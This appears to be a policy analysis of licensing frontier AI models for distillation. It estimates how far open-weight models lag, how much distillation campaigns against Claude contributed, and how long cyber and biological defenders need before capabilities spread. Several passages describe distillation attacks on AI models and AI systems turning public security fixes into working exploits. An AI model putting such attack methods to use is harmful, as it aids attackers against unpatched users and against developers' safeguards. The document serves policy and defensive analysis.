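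The remaining evidence is mixed on whether the gap is narrowing. AISI's estimate of the cyber gap shrank between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap grew slightly, from three months to four. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI also compared countries, counting closed Chinese models along with open-weight ones. It found that China had trailed the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

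Followers have some lasting advantages because they can see which methods worked and can distil the leaders' models, but leaders have more computing power and now release new models every few weeks. These records don't show either side reliably winning. The best available guess for how long open-weight models will take to match a new frontier model is about seven months on general capability, the median in Epoch's data. Past lags have differed from that by up to three months in either direction.

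## What a student gains from an older teacher

Open-weight models have taken about seven months to match a new frontier model, and several of their developers were distilling closed models during that time. The value of a training right depends on how long those developers would have taken without a teacher. If distillation accounts for most of their progress, a licensed company could gain a lot even from an old model, but if it accounts for little, no choice of lag will help licensees much. Experiments show fairly clearly which of a teacher's outputs improve a student, but the evidence on how many months those outputs save is much weaker.

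### What a teacher can and cannot supply

The simplest training material is a final answer, usually with a short explanation. A reasoning trace adds the teacher's working, including its checks and abandoned attempts, so the student can learn how to recover from a mistake. A teacher can also score several of the student's attempts at a problem against a list of criteria, and training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of imitating a text. For a student that will work as an agent, the best material is often the transcript of a whole task, with the commands the teacher ran, what its tools returned, and what it did when a command failed.

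Chinese developers wanted all of these from Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek sought reasoning from Claude and used it as a grader, while Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and agent work. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can target a particular skill by choosing what to ask and how often. But Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation consists of using a model to process and refine existing data. Many models can do that, so a licensee would not need a recent one for that work.

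What a distilled student can do depends partly on its base model (the student before fine-tuning), which the teacher can't supply. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) takes sentences that a distilled model writes on new questions and compares how probable each one was under the teacher and under the base model. Some of the sentences were already probable under both, and training on the teacher's data only made them more probable. To that extent, distillation brings out abilities the student already had, and a company with a weak base model has fewer of them to bring out.

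DeepSeek's distilled models show the effect of the student's size. The company trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3%, its 32-billion-parameter student 94.3%, and its smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, 83.9%. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, the same three models scored 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8%. The smallest student fell much further behind R1 on the science test because a small model can copy a method of working far more easily than it can store all of its teacher's knowledge.

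Reinforcement learning also needs computing power and training environments. An environment, such as a copy of a software project with automatic tests, lets a model attempt tasks and scores the results. Lambert argues that the best models now depend on large amounts of this training, and that a teacher's text cannot replace it because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. A teacher can write tasks and grade the results, but the licensee still has to pay to generate the student's attempts.

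### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) reports the experiment closest to the terms of a real licence. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, did programming and defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI trained one student on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that customers can see, and an identical student on the full traces. It then gave both students a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and tested them on the attack-writing benchmark ExploitBench and a second cyber test, SEC-bench Pro. The scores come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

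| Test | Stage | Taught with summaries (%) | Taught with full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

In these results, each student could use up to about 520,000 tokens of reasoning. When the limit was only about 16,000, the order on ExploitBench reversed, and after reinforcement learning the student taught with summaries led by 18.0% to 13.6%. The most likely explanation is that the other student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

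Full traces clearly helped when tokens were plentiful, but so did reinforcement learning. On SEC-bench Pro, light reinforcement learning raised the score of the student taught with summaries by 29 points, after which full traces gave an advantage of only 8 points. On ExploitBench, however, the advantage of full traces grew from 6 points to 10 after reinforcement learning. A licensee with good training environments could therefore make up some of what it loses by receiving summaries, though probably not all of it.

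OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning limits the transfer of capabilities. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It says it will test other students and training procedures. Policymakers would also want to know how well an untaught student would have done with the same practice, and how the teacher's age affects what a student learns. The published comparison shows neither, because both students had the same teacher.

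*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) ran a broader test on easier questions. The researchers had two open-weight teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense, and kept only the traces that led to correct answers, about 283,000 from each. Two other models then shortened the traces to 9–21% of their original length. The researchers trained four students, with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters, on the full traces, the shortened ones, or the answers alone. In the results below, the teacher was Qwen3.5-397B, Llama-3.3-70B shortened the traces, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights.

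| Student | Answers only (% correct) | Shortened traces (% correct) | Full traces (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 39.0 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 | 62.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.1 | 83.0 | 86.2 |

Full traces gave the best accuracy with every student and both teachers. Shortened traces came fairly close and made training two to nearly eight times as fast. The wording of the shortened trace mattered as well as its length. The smaller students usually did worse with a full trace cut off at the same length than with the rewritten, shortened version.

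The "answers only" column probably understates how useful a licence without traces would be. The answers Griot and colleagues used were mostly single letters and numbers, while a paying customer of a closed model gets an explanation and often a summary of the reasoning. A licensee's results with ordinary customer access would fall between the first two columns, perhaps nearer the second.

### Older and weaker teachers

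No published experiment varies only the age of a frontier teacher, but *Compress-Distill* comes close by accident. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, about half a year before Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B. The older model also has less than a third as many parameters. Students trained on full traces did at least as well with the older teacher in all seven set-ups. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 70.4% with gpt-oss-120B as its teacher and 65.7% with Qwen3.5-397B.

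The two teachers had answered almost the same number of questions correctly, so neither had much more to teach than the other. But gpt-oss-120B's traces were about half as long as the Qwen model's. Students trained on the longer traces sometimes copied their length and hit the output limit before reaching an answer. This result shows that a half-year difference in age need not matter when both teachers can already do the task, but it doesn't show that an older teacher can teach a task it fails at.

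Shorter traces are not always better, though. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two versions of the same teacher, one of them trained further to keep its reasoning short. The two teachers were almost equally accurate, at 58.98% and 58.92%, but the student of the ordinary version scored 58.96% and the student of the terse one 56.88%. The paper suggests that the terse teacher skipped steps that a weaker model still needed.

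*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) covers more pairs of teachers and students. Neither a teacher's size nor its own score reliably predicted how much its students improved. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than one with 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1 did little to improve a much smaller student with 3 billion parameters, and a teacher with 4 billion often failed to improve a larger student with 14 billion.

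This second mismatch matters more for a training right. Most of these students are far smaller than frontier models, while a company such as Reflection AI wants to train a large model that can compete near the frontier. The stronger a student already is, the fewer tasks an old teacher can do that the student cannot. A nine-month lag might barely affect a company that wants a cheap model for reading invoices, but it could remove most of the benefit for the companies the Sequoia essay describes.

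A licensee could test a teacher before paying for much of its output. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test that uses a correct reasoning trace. The tester shows the student part of the trace, has it continue from there several times, and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If the student seldom succeeds even when given most of the solution, the trace is probably too hard to learn from. The problem of choosing the best teacher for a given student is still unsolved, so a licence that offers several old models may be worth more than one that offers only the newest permitted model.

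A closed teacher also competes with free ones. In February, Lambert thought Claude Opus 4.6's skill as an agent made it an unusually valuable teacher, but he expected this advantage to shrink within months as other models caught up. By then, a licensee could instead use an open-weight model as the teacher, with access to its full traces and its probabilities for every word. A closed teacher that supplies only answers might have to be much better than that model to be worth paying for.

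Sometimes a student does not need a stronger teacher. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) compares two models trained for financial reasoning, one on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash and the other on outputs from the student model itself. Both reached the same score. The experiment tested one narrow skill, and Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, which sells to the financial industry and publishes a model of this kind. But the result suggests that some of the gains people credit to a teacher come from selecting good examples and training the student on them.

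A student can also surpass an older teacher. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. Developers can train a student on the outputs of several teachers, add other data, and then improve it through reinforcement learning.

### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

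Anthropic reported in February that campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic argued that such campaigns let rivals acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time that independent development would take, and that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it did not quantify either claim.

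Lambert disagreed. He thought DeepSeek's share was too small to have a noticeable effect on its next model. For the other two companies, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. He agreed that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later-stage training. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, had 20 billion tokens. But he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' later-stage training, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as a time gap. Researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse, so a company needs skill to benefit from them.

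The known volume has since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises its findings on distillation, which include a single campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total. On Lambert's assumption about the length of exchanges, that would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. These figures somewhat weaken his earlier judgement that distillation was not crucial, but they don't refute it, because he also called volume a crude measure of impact.

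Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, is the best case for studying the effects of distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) states that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models while developing one of its own. 杨 (2026) identifies that model as GLM-5.3 in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code, 日本時事新聞 reports. Some of that gain presumably came from improvements Zhipu made to its own training at the same time. Even with distillation, GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability in October.

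In an April analysis, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can let a company reach broad, nearly frontier capabilities with several times less computing power. Olmo 3, for instance, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training. Voters in blind comparisons preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI doubted that the saving could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. It also warned that distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere.

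Epoch AI did not convert its estimate into months, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a follower's effective computing power, counting better methods as well as more chips, grows by a factor g each year. If distillation lets it reach a given level with k times less, it gets there earlier by

12 × ln k ÷ ln g months.

With g = 10, a threefold saving (k = 3) is equivalent to 5.7 months and a twofold saving to 3.6 months. The same saving is equivalent to more time when growth is slower, so with g = 4, a threefold saving is equivalent to 9.5 months.

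These figures are guesses based on patchy evidence, and Lambert's doubts are a reason to prefer the lower ones. If distillation saved about three to five months, open-weight models would have needed ten months to a year to match a new frontier model without it. Distillation would then be important, but not the main reason open-weight models keep up. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has remarked that people who discuss distillation rarely quantify its effect on the gap. This is true of the developers' own reports, which count accounts and exchanges but never estimate how many months a campaign saved.

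A licensee would save less than this estimate suggests, because it would have to wait, whereas the Chinese companies learned from the newest models almost at once. A licensee can also already learn from free Chinese models, which contain some of what their developers took from Claude and GPT, so the right to train on older frontier models is worth only what it adds to those.

A better test is now under way. In October, Anthropic estimated from early evidence that its new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. According to 日本時事新聞, this figure covers reasoning, not ordinary answers. OpenAI has reported a similar improvement in its own tests. If stolen reasoning was a major cause of the catch-up, new open-weight models should start to fall further behind. They have not had time yet, because models released this autumn could still draw on data their developers had collected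 earlier. If the gap is about the same in mid-2027, Lambert will have been right. The test will be imperfect, since the same companies may also gain or lose access to chips in the meantime.

### Student time

Training on the teacher's outputs takes up only a small part of the student time, S. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil R1, from 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a student with 32 billion parameters needs

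6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations.

A modern AI chip might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A hundred of them would finish in a little over five hours. Even with 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range, a thousand chips would need just over two days.

Collecting the outputs need not take long either. A licensee that could send a million requests a day would match MiniMax's 13 million exchanges in two weeks, and it could write its prompts before the lag ended. Changing teachers is also quick. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model in one day.

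Most of the time is spent on other work, such as finding out which data help, running reinforcement learning, fixing what the new data broke, and testing the result. There has not yet been a licensed project, but several cases with known dates give an idea of how long one might take.

| Model | Interval | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | since Moonshot's previous release, Kimi K2.5 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K3 | since Moonshot's previous release, Kimi K2.6 | 2.9 |
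| Claude Fable 5 | from staff access to Mythos Preview until public release | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | since OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini | 4.3 |
| Inkling | since the release of its teacher, Kimi K2.5 | at most 6 |

None of these intervals is exactly S. Moonshot may work on two models at once, in which case each takes longer than the interval between releases. Fable 5 counts only if scaling01 is right that Anthropic distilled it from Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had the advantage of owning the teacher. DeepSeek had to work out how to train a reasoning model, which a company starting today could read about. The figure for Inkling is an upper limit because Yu and colleagues had tested the model by 29 July, six months after Kimi K2.5 came out. Thinking Machines may also have spent much of that time on other stages of training.

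Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for a new training run, and warns that this leaves out the time needed to discover what works. To show how long that can take, it cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The training itself took four weeks. At the other extreme, Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model in about two weeks, though the rumour doesn't cover how long a finished product took.

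Three to four months is a reasonable estimate of S for a company that already has a strong base model, working environments and enough chips. A company that wants to improve one narrow skill might need only a few weeks. One that has to pre-train a base model first could take half a year or more, unless it does so during the lag. A company that learns in January that it may start using a teacher in July can spend the first half of the year on everything that does not require the teacher.

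### Onward spread

Once a licensed company publishes its student's weights, anyone can use that student as a teacher for free. For example, Inkling learned from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight teacher, and anyone can now download Inkling and use it to generate training data. Some of Inkling's skills may come from an even earlier teacher, because Anthropic attributes 3.4 million of the exchanges in its February report to Moonshot. Anthropic did not say which Kimi models were trained on those exchanges, so nobody outside the companies can trace Inkling's skills back that far with confidence.

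An open-weight student is more convenient to learn from than the closed model that taught it. The closed model's developer can hide its reasoning, limit the number of requests and close accounts. Anyone with the chips to run a downloaded student can collect its full reasoning traces and output probabilities in any quantity. The experiments on traces suggest that this convenience could partly make up for the student's lower ability.

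Suppose a closed model comes out on 1 January, L is six months and S is three. The licensed student appears on 1 October with public weights. Companies without a licence, including those the seller refused, can start training their own students from it at once, and those students appear about three months later. By then, a year after the closed model's release, the licence has spread some of that model's skill worldwide, although only one company paid for it.

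Each time one model learns from another, some of the teacher's ability is lost. The students of R1 did worse than R1, and the smallest lost the most. Inkling, which learned from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, scored 65% on CTGT's test of financial reasoning, well below the 82% scored by Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3. The two models differ in many other ways, but learning from Kimi K2.5 evidently did not keep Inkling level with Moonshot's next generation. However, a later student can regain what an earlier one lost if its developer has a better base model or more computing power. A large Chinese company could well make better use of a licensed student's outputs than the licensee made of the original teacher's.

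Students do not always pick up a teacher's less visible traits along with its skills. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the stronger teacher in CTGT's experiment, scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to China than on comparable neutral ones. Every student trained on its financial reasoning stayed at the level of the uncensored American base model. This may reassure a buyer who fears inherited propaganda, but it is less welcome if the trait lost is the teacher's habit of refusing dangerous requests.

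Onward spread matters less if other open-weight models have already caught up with the closed model. If they catch up after seven months, a licensed student released after nine gives outsiders little that they lack. Onward spread matters more for skills in which open-weight models are unusually slow to catch up. The licensed student could be the best freely available teacher of those skills when it is released, unless the seller has withheld them from the licence.

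## How long defenders need before a capability spreads

A student model with public weights can give anyone a skill that only closed models had before. This does little harm for most skills, but for hacking, and even more for biology, defenders need time to prepare first. A lag is one way to give them that time.

AISI uses the term "preparation time" for the months in which a dangerous skill exists only in closed models. During those months, defenders can use the models to find and fix weaknesses, while developers can still monitor customers, block misuse and withdraw a model that proves too dangerous. Developers permanently lose these controls over the skill once an open-weight model has it.

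Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that the first model to reach a given level of ability needs a huge computing cluster, but the cost of matching it falls fast, and a couple of years later a gaming chip may be enough. Governments can therefore keep track of who is at the frontier, but they can't keep a given ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, rare for long. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

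Since the ability will spread anyway, Toner wants to use the delay to build defences. She thinks defenders can get more time from modest friction, such as the existing lag before open-weight equivalents appear, and from better forecasting, which would let them start work before the dangerous model exists. If they know in January what models will be able to do in June, they gain five months, whatever the rule on training rights.

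AISI and Toner both describe how much time defenders get. Anyone setting a lag also has to estimate how much time defenders need (D), which could well be longer. The gap of four to seven months that AISI measured in cyber skills is not evidence about D.

### When more investment helps the defender

Defenders may not gain when everybody's tools improve. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of a ground invasion and of a search for software flaws. In both, when attackers and defenders invest more, the extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. A country that can only afford to wall off half its border gets little protection, because an invader can go round the wall. With twice the money it can wall off the whole border, and its protection much more than doubles.

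In the software model, a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds a of them and the defender finds d, both at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can expect to be left with

a × (1 − d/N)

flaws that it can use. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
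| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly helps the attacker. Beyond the halfway point, the defender has fixed so many flaws that most of the attacker's discoveries are useless. AI that makes searching easier for both sides moves them both down the table, and whether that helps the defender depends on where they started.

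The same formula gives the value of a head start. If the defender finds 70 flaws before the attacker begins, and the attacker then finds 50, the attacker can use only 15 of those 50, compared with 25 if both sides had found 50.

Garfinkel and Dafoe make three assumptions that matter here. The first, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, is probably too pessimistic. They suggest that the flaws found by highly optimised search tools may overlap more than those found by human experts, and any overlap favours the defender. A licensed student learned from its teacher, so the teacher can probably find most of the flaws the student can. A defender who has searched thoroughly with the teacher should be fairly well protected against the student, as long as the fixes have reached users.

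The other two assumptions are too optimistic. The model has a fixed stock of flaws, but real programs change all the time. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that new features, suppliers' changes to their code and even fixes can introduce new flaws. The model also treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it, but someone still has to write a fix, release it and install it on every machine, and the last step is often the slowest.

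Murphy and Stone object more broadly to the theory's assumption that defenders will invest at all. They describe "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. This neglect made some sense when skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI attackers would remove that protection. Such organisations gain little from a head start unless somebody makes them use the time.

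### From discovery to installation

Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, is the best-documented example of how fast defenders can find and fix flaws. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the browser and found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla then built its own search system and later ran it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports fixing 423 security flaws in April 2026. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at roughly 420. That fits Mozilla's chart, which shows 20 to 30 fixes a month through 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March.

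Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them. One such flaw is usually not enough to take over a computer, since Firefox has several layers of protection. Still, some of the bugs had gone undetected through 15 or 20 years of expert testing.

Writing the fixes took far more labour than finding the flaws. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. Few software projects have 100 people available. AI can also write fixes, though less reliably than it finds flaws. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

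The next step is to release the fix. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a fix before users receive the update that contains it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, covers 18 fixes that Mozilla shipped in February and March. The median fix was public for 19 days before its release, which is fast by industry standards. Mozilla has since moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

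Installation times vary much more. Firefox downloads its own updates and needs only a restart. Companies that use Microsoft's automatic system for Windows typically offer an update to 90% of their devices within seven days and force a restart on day 11. Most organisations are slower. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 of them in 2025 and found that they took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the American cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already exploited, down from 38%. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Moody's, the credit-rating company, found a median of 87 days for such flaws.

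An organisation that installs an update promptly may still be exposed. In October, GitLab, whose software many companies use to store and manage code, fixed a flaw that had the highest possible severity score and affected versions going back 12 years. Alpine Linux, a volunteer project that makes an operating system, upgraded its GitLab server but discovered after an attempted break-in that the upgrade alone had left the flaw open, because the weakness was in Ruby, a separate component. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the project rebuilt the server.

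Installing fixes slowly used to be less dangerous because attackers were slow too. An expert can tell from a published fix roughly where the flaw is, but turning that knowledge into an exploit (a working attack on the flaw) took skill and time. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. The security company Mandiant analyzed 25 flaws in 2020 and found that attackers had needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

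AI has removed most of that delay. Given the 18 Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight in about 12 hours. It finished the first in under an hour, 18 days before users would have received the update. These exploits worked against one component of Firefox running without the browser's other protections. For 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code is secret, the model produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

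Unlike Mythos Preview, which was limited to approved users, GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model available to everyone. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of whether GLM-5.3 could use fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attack took 12 hours. Each attack let the attacker read files on the computer of anyone who visited a particular web page.

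The $1,000 covers only the computing for one attack after the groundwork was complete. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox research, and a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser without success. A criminal group starting from nothing would therefore spend much more on its first attack than on later ones. It would also have to lure victims to the page and avoid detection.

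Mythos Preview reached its first outside partners on 7 April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two more weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defenders therefore had less than five months between the two releases. Both models can turn a published fix into an attack faster than most organisations can install the fix, though the Anthropic and Epoch AI tests differ too much to show that the models are equally good at it.

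Figures on how soon attacks follow a flaw's disclosure differ widely. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) calculated a median interval of 272 days for 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue, with 47% taking more than a year. The two figures can't be combined, because Heaton's data go back much further and seem to use the date when CISA listed a flaw, which can be long after the first attack. Heaton's result still indicates that old, unpatched flaws remain useful to attackers for years, so a burst of fixing helps only those who eventually install the fixes.

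The figures for each step give a rough estimate of D for software. Mozilla took about three months to get from Anthropic's first reports in February to the peak in April. Adding 19 days for release and 43 to 87 days for installation gives 152 to 196 days, or about five to six and a half months. The steps overlap for flaws found early, and the numbers come from different kinds of software, so the sum could easily be wrong by a month or two. The installation times are medians, so about half of the fixes would still be uninstalled at the end of this period.

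Firefox users need less time, perhaps three and a half months, because the browser updates itself. Power stations, factories and hospitals take longer to update. The technology blogger jyn argues that deploying fixes is now harder than finding flaws, because critical systems often require an in-person visit or a carefully staged rollout to avoid downtime. Many medical and industrial devices can be updated only in fixed maintenance windows, or only by their manufacturer. For those systems D is probably more than a year, and no plausible lag would be long enough.

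### Flaws that a head start misses

A head start protects only against the flaws that defenders find and fix in time. Mozilla does not think it has found them all. Its *The zero-days are numbered* describes the places where an attacker could strike as finite but, until now, too many to defend completely. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more unknown flaws in Firefox. They may have been in new code or too hard for earlier models to find. Whatever the reason, one of the world's best-tested programs still had many flaws to find seven months after a record clean-up.

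Epoch AI's experiment had a similar result. GLM-5.3's attacks on the latest Firefox versions all relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Either the April search with a stronger model had missed it, or somebody had introduced it since. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it. Searching for flaws with the teacher model therefore gives good but incomplete protection against a student model.

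Finding and fixing more flaws protects people who restart their browser every day, but it can increase the danger for anyone who updates late, such as someone with a two-year-old version. Attackers could learn about a weakness in older versions from each of Mozilla's 423 fixes. When an exploit took weeks of expert work, nobody could use so many clues. At $1,000 or $2,000 per exploit, a criminal group could use many of them.

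Flaws can also leak before a fix exists. In October, a leak revealed two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, and forced its maintainers to schedule emergency fixes, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). A plan that depends on fixing flaws in secret for months has to allow for leaks.

Some defences also work against flaws that nobody has found. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out whole classes of memory errors. Mozilla gives an example from its own logs. Researchers had repeatedly escaped one of Firefox's protective layers by the same general route, so Mozilla redesigned the browser to block that route instead of repairing each case. AI models later tried it many times and failed. Rebuilding software like this takes longer than patching it, and a lag of a few months would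 cover only the start of the work.

Nathan Lambert has argued that the danger was exaggerated from the start. In the early autumn he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he thought had crossed the same capability threshold, had been public for over a month with few signs of unusual damage. A rush of critical disclosures then followed, including the GitLab and PHP flaws, in what people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it, and accepts that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

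Lambert is right that an attack requires several things besides a working exploit. But GLM-5.3 is a poor test of his claim about April, because by the time its weights came out, defenders had spent nearly five months repairing software with Mythos Preview and similar models. Few attacks in September might mean either that this head start worked or that it was unnecessary.

Statistics on attacks can't yet give a value for D. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was making attacks faster and larger but its effect on their frequency was unknown, partly because better detection also raises the number of recorded attacks. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities were discovered and exploited.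 Neither finding shows how long defenders need, because faster discovery helps whichever side acts on it first.

### Biology, persuasion and fraud

Software companies can send a repair to a billion devices in a week, but the closest equivalent for the human immune system is a vaccine, which takes much longer to develop and distribute. Even during the COVID-19 emergency, the first vaccine approved in the West took about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and distributing it took many more months. A defence against an engineered disease could take longer, since nobody would know in advance which disease to prepare for.

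Toner's list of biological defences consists of vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens at once, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and screening of DNA orders. She describes the list as a non-expert's sketch, but none of these projects looks like it could be finished within months. When she wrote, OpenAI had already reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, so in her view the adaptation buffer for that ability had begun.

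Defenders have one advantage in biology. Murphy and Stone observe that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, whereas a cyberattack requires only a laptop. Someone with a dangerous recipe still has to obtain materials, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. In DNA-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so screening protects well only when nearly all suppliers do it carefully. Complete coverage is conceivable because the number of suppliers is limited, but it depends on laws and inspections in many countries.

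For biology, D, the time defenders need, is probably several years. After a lag that long, the licensed teacher model would be worse than models licensees could download for free. If a student model could pass on serious biological skills, the seller would have to exclude those skills from the licence, because no lag short enough to keep the licence useful would give defenders enough time.

Defenses against persuasion and fraud depend on people's habits, which no company can update the way it updates software. If AI can imitate a relative's voice on the phone, families have to learn to call back before sending money. Banks may need to delay unusual transfers, and newspapers may need to check recordings more carefully. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) argues that controls on which AI systems exist and how they spread become less practical as the number of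 developers grows, and that these controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. It recommends that societies also work on adapting.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory offers limited guidance on attacks on people, such as phishing, which they leave to future work. Their result holds only if the defender can eventually cover every point of attack. A fixed program has a finite number of flaws, but a fraudster can invent a new story after the public has learned to recognise the last one, and companies hire new staff who have never heard any of these stories.

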